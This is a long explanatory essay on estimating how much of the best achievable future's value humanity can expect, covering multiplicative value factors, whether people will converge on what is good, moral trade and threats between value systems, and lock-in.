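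This partly answers the objection that there might be hundreds of factors, which would make the value of the future absurdly small. A long list usually comes from dividing large questions into smaller ones, and mistakes on smaller questions should lose less value. If 66 factors each averaged 0.5, the expected value would be about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a perfect future. But the best feasible future would also get many things wrong, so F would be about 0.3%.

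Adding still more factors eventually makes the scale unusable. F reaches its lowest point, about 0.08%, at around 40 factors and then rises again, to 10% with 100 factors and above 1 with more than about 120. F rises because more and more of the expected value comes from futures too rare to affect the 99.99th percentile. The best 0.01% of futures contribute about 0.2% of the expected value with five factors, and about 99.9% with 100. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of Forethought's argument, a reader called OscarD asked whether anything important happens in the last 0.01%. With five or ten factors hardly anything does, but anyone using a very long list of factors would need to define the top of the scale differently.

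In the same comments, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that if value depends on many factors, a society that fixes some of them will still get others badly wrong. Setting one factor to 1 doubles the expected value whether there are five factors or 100, but with 100 it rises only from about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Shulman concluded that much more is at stake in worlds where better reasoning and bargaining lead people to get things right systematically. MacAskill agreed that this would follow with 100 factors but thought it might not with five.

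### Whether the factors multiply

Multiplication assumes that success in one area cannot make up for failure in another. If a future with little diversity but great happiness is still very good, then happiness can at least partly make up for the lack of diversity, and another rule fits better. The table applies four rules to the same five independent factors. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product.

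| Value of the future | Expected value | Best feasible value | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.03 | 0.64 | 4.9% |
| Lowest factor | 0.17 | 0.84 | 20% |
| Geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.91 | 44% |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.92 | 55% |

Multiplying the factors gives a lower value than scoring the future by its worst feature alone, because moderate flaws in the other features also reduce the product. The choice of rule changes F about 11-fold, roughly as much as the choice between two factors and seven.

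The product and the geometric mean always rank certain futures in the same order, since taking a fifth root preserves order, and differ only in how they rank gambles. If a civilisation scores 0.5 on all five factors, its future is as good as a 1 in 32 chance of perfection with extinction otherwise under the product, but as good as an even chance under the geometric mean. An estimator therefore has to decide how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting to fix every flaw at once.

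Total utilitarians have a principled reason to multiply some factors, because total wellbeing is the number of people times their average wellbeing. People who treat freedom, knowledge and diversity as separate goods have no such formula, so the gamble is probably their best guide to how much value a single failure destroys.

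## Judging whether people in power will agree on what is good and pursue it

Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People could likewise reach a near-best future by working out what the best futures are like and then trying to bring one about.

Even a small chance of success can make a large difference to F. In the five-factor model, where nobody makes this special effort, the expected value of the future is 0.031 of a perfect one. Suppose there is also a chance c that people aim for the best future and achieve it in full. As long as c is above 1 in 10,000, the best feasible future is then a perfect one, and

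F = c + (1 − c) × 0.031

F is about 0.04 if c is 1%, 0.08 if c is 5% and 0.22 if c is 20%. If c is above roughly 3%, most of the expected value comes from futures in which people deliberately pursued what is good and achieved it.

### What convergence requires

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, this kind of success requires most people with power to agree on what makes a future good, to be right about it, and to be motivated to act on it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay expected this to happen under reasonably good conditions. On that view, even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what is best and bringing it about.

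Convergence needs people who want to promote whatever is good, and who would change their plans if they discovered that they were wrong about what that is. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. Suppose Bob asks to speak to the manager of a shop. If he has a complaint, he wants to see the manager *de dicto*, because he wants to see whoever has the job. If he only wants to chat because the manager is his friend, he wants to see the manager *de re*, and will lose interest when he learns that someone else now has the job. Likewise, someone who fights racism may be motivated *de re* by that particular cause, and would carry on even if she learned that something else was more important.

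Some philosophers find this motive fetishistic, since a good friend visits you in hospital because they care about you, not because visiting is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, reaching one would be a coincidence unless enough people were trying to. The criticism may be fair as a judgement of character, but it doesn't change how narrow that range is.

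Convergence on what is good could also fail to produce a good future. Competition might shape the future more than anyone's choices, false but catchy ideas might crowd out true ones, or early decisions might leave later generations unable to act on what they learn. If only a minority comes to want what is best, the outcome depends on how well it can bargain with everyone else.

### Present agreement and past progress

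People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Some of their remaining disputes are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But the agreement is mostly about means and, like the agreement between theories of wellbeing, may break down once people can pursue their ends directly. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities. With unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it.

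People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence of what people would believe without the pressure.

Nobody has reflected on ethics for very long. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a random walk in which everyone starts from the same place. The expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so people who reflect for 10,000 times as long end up 100 times as far apart. However, this assumes that nothing draws the walkers together, which is the point in dispute. If each step also took them 1% of the way back towards a common point, their typical distance from it would level off at about seven steps, however long they walked. The comparison is a reason to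 treat present agreement as weak evidence of future agreement, but it is no independent reason to expect people to drift apart.

Optimists can also point out that prevailing views about slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved over the last few centuries. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that moral debate has tended to end in agreement, and that this is good evidence for moral truths that reasonable people can discover. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* responds with explanations that don't appeal to moral truth. Forethought suggests several of its own. Liberal values may have spread through historical luck, and might not have prevailed if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. They may suit industrial economies, in which case the trend could stop when human labour loses its economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier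 and war less likely.

It is unclear whether values are converging. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, who found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on subjects such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Acceptance rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. MacAskill and Moorhouse had not vetted the study, and they warn that such results depend on which values researchers choose to measure.

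Whether the past counts as progress also depends on one's moral view. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian could see today's smaller population as an enormous loss of wellbeing, though hardly anyone counts it among the moral failures of the last two centuries.

Even real progress may have depended on victims being able to demand it. Oppressed groups won many of their rights by organising, protesting and going on strike. The 200 million or so chickens that humans slaughter each day cannot do this, and neither can people who will never exist or digital minds designed never to complain. This argument can be overstated, since Britain pressed many other countries to give up slavery although British people were not the victims. But the mistakes that could do the most harm in future are often ones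 with no victims able to object.

### Better advice, greater wealth and more patience

Nick Bostrom once compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. If he is right, superintelligent advisers might settle moral questions that humans have failed to settle for millennia. At the least, they should correct mistakes of fact and logic. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* notes that people who pay attention to results tend to abandon policies that fail, and gives the example of the Chinese government telling the Cuban government to adopt market reforms. But the post predicts that more than one moral outlook will survive any amount of learning. Without contradicting themselves, a negative utilitarian might conclude that no life should exist anywhere, and others might conclude that the universe should be full of happy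 life.

Advice also helps only people who want it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to advance it. People could likewise tell AI advisers to take for granted a religion or the overriding importance of biological humans. Others may hear the advice and ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger, but who will probably still buy their partner a birthday present. An adviser could try to explain the reasoning, but it might be as hard to follow as an explanation of online privacy would be for a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

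Abundance could make people behave more altruistically without changing their values. Suppose someone's satisfaction is f(x) + y, where x is spending on themselves, y is spending on good causes, and f rises more and more slowly as x grows. They will spend on themselves until they would get more satisfaction from giving the next dollar away, and then give away the rest. If they reach that point at $1 million a year, they will give away 90% of an income of $10 million and 99.9% of an income of $1 billion. After advanced AI, the people who steer society might be millions of times richer than we are, so they could devote most of their resources to good causes even if they are only slightly altruistic.

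The same reasoning can just as easily work against altruism. Suppose this person also likes collecting galaxies and never tires of it, so that a dollar spent on galaxies is always worth 1.01 times as much to them as a dollar given away. They would then spend their whole surplus on galaxies. Forethought's other examples of desires that may never level off include wanting more copies of oneself, more shrines to one's own image, or more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. As people get richer, more of their spending goes to whichever desire levels off least, and that desire need not be altruistic, let alone aimed at what is really good.

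Today's billionaires offer weak evidence of how people use great wealth. They own about $16 trillion, which at an assumed real return of 5% would bring in $800 billion a year. Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income. This figure may understate their generosity, because they probably reinvest most of their income. Forethought guesses that gifts make up 20–50% of what they spend. They could later give the reinvested money to good causes or leave it to heirs.

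Christiano argues that influence will pass to patient people, who save while others spend, but this would also take time. Suppose patient people own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. They would own half of all wealth after about 240 years, but less than 2% after 30 years. If people make the decisive choices within a few decades, patience will hardly have affected who makes them. Patient people can also have any goal, from a lasting dynasty to the triumph of a false ideology. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good, because so many unknown factors will shape it.

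### With and without moral truth

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and anti-realists deny this. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence is unlikely whichever view is correct, though for different reasons.

If realism is true, people everywhere can discover the same truth about what is good, so they are more likely to agree. But that truth may be far from anything they want. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that make them untrustworthy. If these arguments are right, human values should change drastically, and people might find the results alien.

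Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. Externalists think this is possible. If they are right, a society could accept the correct morality and carry on as before, much as many people believe they should give more to charity and don't. Internalists think that moral belief always brings some motivation with it. If they are right, people who suspect that the moral truth is demanding have a reason not to find out. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that, on strong forms of moral realism, people might come to want the good as they reflect.

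For the anti-realist case, MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on subjectivism, the view that what is good relative to a person depends on that person's own attitudes, often those they would have after ideal reflection. The gap between what is good and what people want is then much smaller, but different people have less reason to reach the same view of what is good. To do so, even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on which kinds of brain or computer produce pleasure most efficiently and on which experiences are best. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that quenching a great thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. One could reply that we are drawn to all of them, but people also value experiences they are not otherwise drawn to, such as those that take them out of their comfort zone. People who aren't classical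 utilitarians must settle further questions, including how to trade different goods against each other. People must also decide how to reflect, including how far to trust their intuitions when a simpler theory conflicts with them.

Suppose there are ten such choices with three options each. If reflection leads people to options at random, two people have a 1 in 59,049 chance of agreeing on everything. If each person instead has a 95% chance of settling on the same popular option at each choice, the chance that two people agree on everything is about 36%. So the estimate depends heavily on how strongly human nature, or something else, pulls people towards the same answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think human nature is far too weak to produce such agreement. They therefore doubt the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. They think that either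 something about the world leads very different minds to the same values, or even humans will diverge.

An estimator who is unsure about realism should work out the chance of convergence separately for each case. Suppose realism and anti-realism are equally likely. If realism is true, there is a 60% chance of accurate agreement and a 20% chance that people then act on it. If anti-realism is true, the chances are 2% and 90%. The overall chance of convergence is

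0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.069

Multiplying the average chance of agreement by the average chance of motivation would give 0.31 × 0.55, or about 0.17. That is far too high, because in this example agreement is likely only where motivation is weak.

### Optimism about reflection

Some people expect reflection to lead humans to agree on values even if there is no moral truth to find. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Nate Soares on sorting futures into bins, predicts that extrapolating his own values would give the same ultimate answers as extrapolating everyone's. He thinks that he would want everyone's values to count, and that his selfish desires would be satisfied almost immediately, leaving the rest of the cosmos for other minds.

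MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that a desire for others to get what they want would help. But they doubt that anyone can count on having that desire after a process that changes them and everyone else almost beyond recognition. They compare this hope to a six-year-old's belief that they and a classmate will be best friends forever. Bensinger's prediction is also only about his own values. If he ends up wanting everyone's values to count and another powerful person ends up wanting a single religion on every planet, they will not have converged.

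Christiano expects human values to favour reflection and not to diverge too widely as people reflect. He also suspects that altruists would create most of the value in the future, as he judges it, even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. But he says his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals. People who enjoy moral argument are probably more willing than most to change their lives because of one, so they may be a poor guide to how people in power will behave.

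Carlsmith calls the expectation that most humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", though he thinks a great many humans would run the universe far better than an AI with some arbitrary goal. His work on idealised values explores why even one person's reflection may not lead to a single set of values. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that compute something Carlsmith cannot understand, which it describes as "kind of like happiness". This version may have discovered something precious or may have gone astray, and if subjectivism is true, no independent truth can settle which.

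He finds no neutral way to choose the right process of reflection. A person's current preferences about how to reflect may conflict, and asking what they would prefer after ideal reflection is circular, like voting on which voting system to use. The order in which people encounter ideas could also change the views they reach. If a certain novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, it is unclear whether ideal reflection includes reading it.

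Carlsmith accepts that different processes might agree on a lot. For example, hardly any of his possible future selves would devote the universe to eating as many bricks as possible. On an easygoing view, a civilisation might need to do little more than rule out such absurd or terrible goals, but on a fussy view, most of the achievable value depends on which of the remaining goals it chooses.

### Whether self-interest could be enough

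Hardly anyone in history has worked to make the whole world rich, but the world is now far richer than it was, because people seeking their own gain found they could benefit by trading with others. Adam Smith observed that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest. Perhaps people who care only about their own lives could produce a great future in the same way.

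On an easygoing view, people in power might agree on what is good and pursue it, since common-sense utopia consists largely of people living as they wish. But self-interested people would still need some reason to treat animals and digital minds well.

On a fussy view, self-interest leads to a near-best future only if what is best for each person matches what is best overall. Forethought describes two assumptions that together could make them match. The first is that the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it. The second, which it calls meta-ethical hedonism, is that goodness is a quality of experiences that people perceive directly, so having a good experience makes them more likely to believe it is good. People would then tend to discover the same wonderful experiences and seek more of them. Forethought adds that the result might be similar if wellbeing consists of getting what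 you want.

Even then, the best experiences may require minds so unlike ours that nobody could have those experiences and remain the same person. Self-interested people would have no reason to create such minds unless they stopped caring about remaining themselves. They would also have little reason to create as many happy lives as they could. If everyone alive needed only 1% of the available resources for a perfect life and left the rest unused, the future would score 0.01 on a linear view. Christiano adds that self-interested people might fill the future with productive minds that feel no joy, and he doubts that any law of nature makes productive minds happy.

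Something similar applies to goods that people pursue for other reasons. Almost any ambitious project requires knowledge and engineering, so if these are valuable in themselves, a civilisation will create some value without trying. But it will create far less than if it pursued them for their own sake, just as someone who buys books only to be well read will own far fewer than someone who wants as many as possible.

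### Evidence that should move the estimate

Researchers can put the same moral questions to many AI systems. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already answered. Most models favoured care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more than the Americans did. Priorities differed systematically between companies' models, and each company's larger models were further from the human answers. However, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. Neither result shows whether more capable models are getting closer to the moral truth, since their answers also reflect how companies train them.

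Agreement between models can also mislead as evidence that different cultures' values converge. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested Chinese models with a questionnaire on six moral dimensions and 19 questions from the World Values Survey, and found that American values persist in them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* notes that training mainly on English text can skew models towards Western values, which would explain the result without any reflection. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) use "convergence" to mean that a model's performance stabilises when it is repeatedly instructed to improve its answers. They found that this happened as the instructions activated moral concepts that made the models less uncertain. A model can stabilise in this way without moving closer to one that started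 with different values.

A better test would start with people or AI systems that hold clearly different values, let them reflect separately for a long time with good information, and measure whether their values become more similar. If AI systems trained on very different material independently reached the same unfamiliar moral conclusions, that should raise the estimated chance that people will agree on what is actually good, though a shared flaw in the systems' reasoning could produce the same result. If people who began with similar values steadily drifted apart, the estimate should fall.

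Testing motivation would require observing behaviour. If people who accept a moral conclusion that demands sacrifice usually act on it, or if political leaders choose AI advisers that are free to challenge their values, convergence is more likely. In the five-factor model calculation, evidence that raised the chance of convergence from 1% to 5% would roughly double F.

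## Judging how far trade between value systems can make up for disagreement

People who disagree about what is good can still help each other achieve it. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to the world's poor. Neither changes their moral views, but each thinks the deal makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because people's moral views differ.

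Trade can work even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. Suppose each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective per dollar as the other. Each then sees the original plan as worth $500 to their own side, and should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

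Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the same reasoning to control of the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them even if most wild habitats disappear. If each side has an even chance of winning a fight for control, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects. Tomasik suggests that each side might then get about 60 for certain.

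The outcome of a bargain also depends on each side's power. If the ecologists in Tomasik's example have an 80% chance of winning, a standard bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives them about 88 and the welfarists 34. If the welfarists are right about what is good, compromise has raised the future's score only from 0.20 to 0.34. An estimate of F should therefore use the bargain's score on the correct view, which may be much lower than the average of the participants' scores.

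### Dividing the galaxies

The gains from trade can be far larger when groups want different things. Forethought imagines a future in which most people have common-sense values and a smaller group is total utilitarian. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians get all the other galaxies, about 20 billion of them. The majority gives up almost nothing it cares about.

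The majority still needs a reason to agree, so if the utilitarians begin with 1% of everything, they can offer their share of the Milky Way in exchange for distant galaxies. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes an auction in which people with easily satisfied preferences bid up the prices of nearby resources, while distant ones stay cheap. If nobody else wants the distant galaxies, the future's score on the utilitarian view could rise from 0.01 to almost 1.

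Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom give a similar example in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They expect that some digital minds could get far more wellbeing than humans out of the same resources. For a total utilitarian, giving those minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01% would be about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, it might be over 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of such a rich civilisation's wealth would be vastly more than humans own today. They think this arrangement would be harder to keep stable once the digital minds outnumbered and outpaced humans. They suggest, among other things, making most of the digital minds happy beings who want to uphold the agreement and who design their successors to want the same.

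Groups can also trade if they value different kinds of resources. In another of Tomasik's examples, one group wants planets for their iron and carbon, to make paperclips, and another wants stars for their energy, to simulate flourishing minds. Suppose the paperclip makers would get 90% of their value from planets and 10% from stars, and the other group the reverse. If they split both resources evenly, each group gets 50% of the value it would get from owning everything. If the paperclip makers take all the planets and the other group takes all the stars, each gets 90%. Differences in patience and attitudes to risk also make trade possible. An impatient group might sell its claims on the distant future for goods it can use now, and a cautious one might give up a galaxy that aliens may already occupy for something smaller but certain.

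A single arrangement can sometimes serve two values at once. If hedonists control half the galaxies and people who care only about wisdom control the rest, each group scores 0.5 when it uses its half purely for its own value. If they can design societies that are 80% as good as possible on both views, and build them everywhere, each scores 0.8. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two partners can at most double what they get this way.

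A small minority can gain proportionally more from trade if others lose little by giving it what it wants. Suppose people who care about digital minds own 1% of the galaxies, and the majority could treat its own digital minds well by giving up 0.5% of the value it gets from its resources. If the minority hands over its galaxies in return for good treatment everywhere, the majority's score rises from 0.99 to 0.995, and good treatment spreads from 1% of the galaxies to all of them.

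### When everyone wants the same galaxies

Trade achieves much less between people with linear views who want to do different things with the same matter. If one group wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and the paperclip makers are twice as powerful, they might divide the universe two to one. But as Tomasik notes, the paperclip makers would be just as happy with a two-thirds chance of getting everything, so all they gain from a deal is the resources that fighting would use up. A group whose returns increase with scale would rather gamble. If the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, an even chance of all the matter in the universe has twice the expected value of a guaranteed half.

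Groups that seem similar can be especially poor trading partners. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship serves both gods.

If the correct view is linear, much therefore depends on how many other people with linear preferences its supporters have to share with. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, such people make up about 10/N of all people with roughly linear preferences.

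With N = 1,000, the guess implies that 100 out of 1,000 people have linear preferences, meaning they want as many galaxies as they can get, and that one of those 100 is an altruist. If all 1,000 start with equal resources and the other 900 sell their claims on distant space cheaply, the altruist's share of that space rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The future then scores about 0.01 on the correct view, provided that the altruist holds that view and the other 99 produce nothing of value with their galaxies.

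The share would fall to 0.2% if altruists disagreed among themselves and only one in five held the correct view. It would also fall to 0.2% if half of all people, instead of a tenth, came to have linear preferences. Forethought thinks the number of people with such preferences may well grow as people get richer and AI helps them reflect.

Forethought reaches a more hopeful figure with a later model. It uses the name "bodhisattvas" for people who hold the correct values and devote most of their resources to them, and "rivals" for people with incompatible linear aims. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals of equal wealth, the fraction of value achieved is

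B / (B + R)

This is 50% if the two groups are equally common, 9% if there are ten rivals for each bodhisattva, and 0.1% if there are a thousand. Forethought finds it plausible that the groups are about equally common, since both consist of the unusual people who care what happens in distant galaxies. The earlier guess amounts to 99 rivals for each bodhisattva, which gives 1%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 50, and nobody has the data to choose between them, so estimates of F on a linear view should cover several ratios.

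### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear views can gain much more from trade if they also share an aim. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as the shared good, and simulations of other people hardly at all.

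Acting alone, everyone makes simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good. Each person values a galaxy of simulations only 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so everyone ends up 1,000 times better off by their own standards. With fewer than 1,000 people, the deal would not be worth making. If the shared good is the only thing that really matters, the deal raises the future's score from 0 to 1, even though everyone is almost entirely selfish.

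Such deals are hard to arrange, because each person would most like to keep making simulations while everyone else pays for the shared good. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If only 90% need to sign, some people may refuse and hope that enough others agree. Someone might even alter their own mind to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore thinks the most promising method is the one societies already use, in which a government taxes people and spends the money on what they vote for.

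People may also agree on the wrong shared good. A million people could agree to punish wrongdoers harshly or to leave most of space as a nature reserve. People might also form smaller groups. A nationalist who values their nation's benefit 100 times as much as the universal good would rather join a billion compatriots than 10 billion people worldwide. Many people now give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much those causes achieve per dollar. If they keep doing so, coordination will not make them give more.

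A more speculative argument gives people a reason not to leave shared goods for others to fund. If the universe contains enormous numbers of people who reason as you do, your decision to fund a shared good is evidence that they will fund it too, so even a lone dictator might have a reason to contribute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, MacAskill said that this argument makes him more optimistic but that its premises are too controversial to rely on. He also worried that the aims most civilisations share would be ones such as knowledge and survival, which may be only a means to what is good.

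### Threats

Someone who can improve the world by another person's standards can usually make it worse by those standards too. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob loses resources he would have used well if he gives in, and animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

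Offers and threats can be hard to tell apart. Ord notes that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. He doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people who thought their offers were doing more harm than good would stop making them. His argument is less reassuring when the other side can make demands without waiting for an offer.

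Carrying out threats could cancel the gains from trade even if it uses few resources. Suppose trade raises the future's score from 0.1 to 0.5, but 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats. If the harm is 40 times as large as the good those resources could do, it subtracts 0.4 and brings the score back to 0.1. If it is more than 50 times as large, the score falls below zero and the future is worse than extinction.

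Views that weigh bad things heavily are therefore the most exposed to threats. These include views that prioritise preventing suffering, and views that count good and bad separately and limit how much good things can add but not how much bad things can subtract. Even a view that weighs good and bad equally is exposed if terrible things take fewer resources to produce than wonderful ones. Coordination can add to the danger, because a group that has agreed on shared goals may be easier to threaten with something all its members hate.

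Even if nobody ever carries out a threat, people with the correct values could lose most of their resources to extortion, particularly if they are less willing than others to make threats. A legal system might prevent this, but Forethought is not sure that groups with very different values would all accept one, or that it would last. There is little public research on such threats, partly because people who study them worry that publishing their work could encourage people to make threats.

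### How each kind of view fares

Forethought concludes that whether trade would produce a mostly-great future depends on which view is correct and on whether people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

| The correct view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, good and bad combined first, bad not weighed heavily | Likely | Likely |
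| Ceiling on value, good and bad combined first, bad weighed heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling on value, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, possibly worse than extinction | Likely |
| No ceiling, bad not weighed heavily | Unlikely unless the view can share resources with others | Unlikely unless the view can share resources with others |
| No ceiling, bad weighed heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely unless the view can share resources with others |

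On views that count good and bad separately, with a limit on each, a vast civilisation will probably reach the limit on good, but threats that are carried out will also push the bad to its limit. If the limit on bad is at least as large as the limit on good, the total value is zero or less.

The "likely" in the right-hand column for these views seems too generous. With a low ceiling on value, a single miserable star system can remove half the value of everything else. Such misery could arise even without threats, for example if someone profits from badly treated digital workers or insists on keeping a wilderness full of predators. Supporters of the correct view could offer each such owner a lot to stop, but a single refusal might be enough to lose much of the future's value.

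Forethought argues that many views on which value has an upper limit could be almost fully satisfied with a tiny share of the universe. Setting that share aside would leave nearly all of the universe for other uses, and would still produce a near-best future if one of these views is correct.

### What trade needs

Trade can help the correct view only if some of its supporters have something to trade with, which is less likely if few people hold power. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the model in *The value of moral diversity* implies that 100 rulers chosen at random would achieve about 1% of the possible value on average, and 10,000 rulers about 43%. Adding more rulers helps little, because the average levels off at 50%. A group that seized power would probably do worse than a random group of the same size, since its members would tend to think alike.

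Having more rulers also raises the chance that one of them wants to destroy everything and is able to. When Forethought adds such people to the model, using what it calls a wild guess about how common they are, the best number of rulers is about 10,000. Forethought thinks a single person is unlikely to have that much destructive power, and that the ideal number is probably higher given everything the model leaves out.

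People must also be able to trust each other's promises. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Ord thinks inspections, deposits and contracts can deal with the first problem, but contracts can't solve the second. Superintelligent AI might make agreements unbreakable and very easy to negotiate, but it could not make messages travel faster than light. Tomasik calculates that if delegates from across the Virgo Supercluster, a region 110 million light-years wide, met at its centre, they would need about 110 million years to travel there and send home a decision. He concludes that it would be easiest to divide up space before anyone sets out to settle it.

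Trade also requires majorities to leave minorities free to pursue what they value. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider some of the best goods money can buy. A future majority could likewise outlaw the most valuable experiences or ways of life because it finds them strange. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is more optimistic, arguing that markets and democratic institutions can keep supplying public goods and accommodating reasonable disagreement in the far future, and that adapting them is better than inventing radically new ones. But a government that is strong enough to tax everyone for a shared good can also ban what most voters dislike, so trade would need firm protection for minorities as well as a capable state.

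The timing of the bargain matters too. People who are not yet rich may give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for comfort and security, which require almost none of the universe's resources. Forethought warns that they may be much harder to satisfy once they are rich. An early bargain could therefore leave more resources for people with the correct values, but fewer people would have had time to work out what those values are.

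## Allowing for lock-in

Agreement and trade take time, and a civilisation may settle its course before either has done much good. Someone estimating F needs to judge how likely that is and how good the settled course would be.

### What counts as lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at some time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those a well-informed observer would assign, like the observer whose forecasts set the top of the value scale. Human extinction is a lock-in by this definition. So is the departure of settlers from Earth in many directions, if they can never coordinate again, even though nobody yet knows what each group will build.

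Ord's book *The Precipice* instead uses "lock-in" for features of the future that are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on whose options count. Suppose AI systems run the world, and their designers made them dislike certain reforms. The AI systems could introduce the reforms at any time but never will. The uncertainty definition covers this case, but it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's best guess from a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, even though the two could have very different values of F.

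MacAskill, in Forethought's essay on the subject, calls this the best definition he knows but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests that escape is impossible, but some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course and don't. It also suggests a sharp boundary that doesn't exist. If the United States or China became dominant after the arrival of superintelligence, its government might later change a great deal, but which country had become dominant could still affect the value of the far future. Persistent path-dependence requires that history could easily have gone another way, that the effect lasts for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and that it predictably changes the future's expected value.

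### Good and bad lock-in

An illustrative example shows how lock-in enters the estimate. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 40% chance of an early lock-in, after which the future is worth 0.03 on average, and a 60% chance of staying open through this century, after which it is worth 0.15 on average. Then

F = 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.102

The 0.03 is about what the five-factor model gives when nobody aims at the best future, and the 0.15 is what it gives with a 12% chance that people aim at it and achieve it. The example therefore assumes that early lock-in eliminates the chance of convergence.

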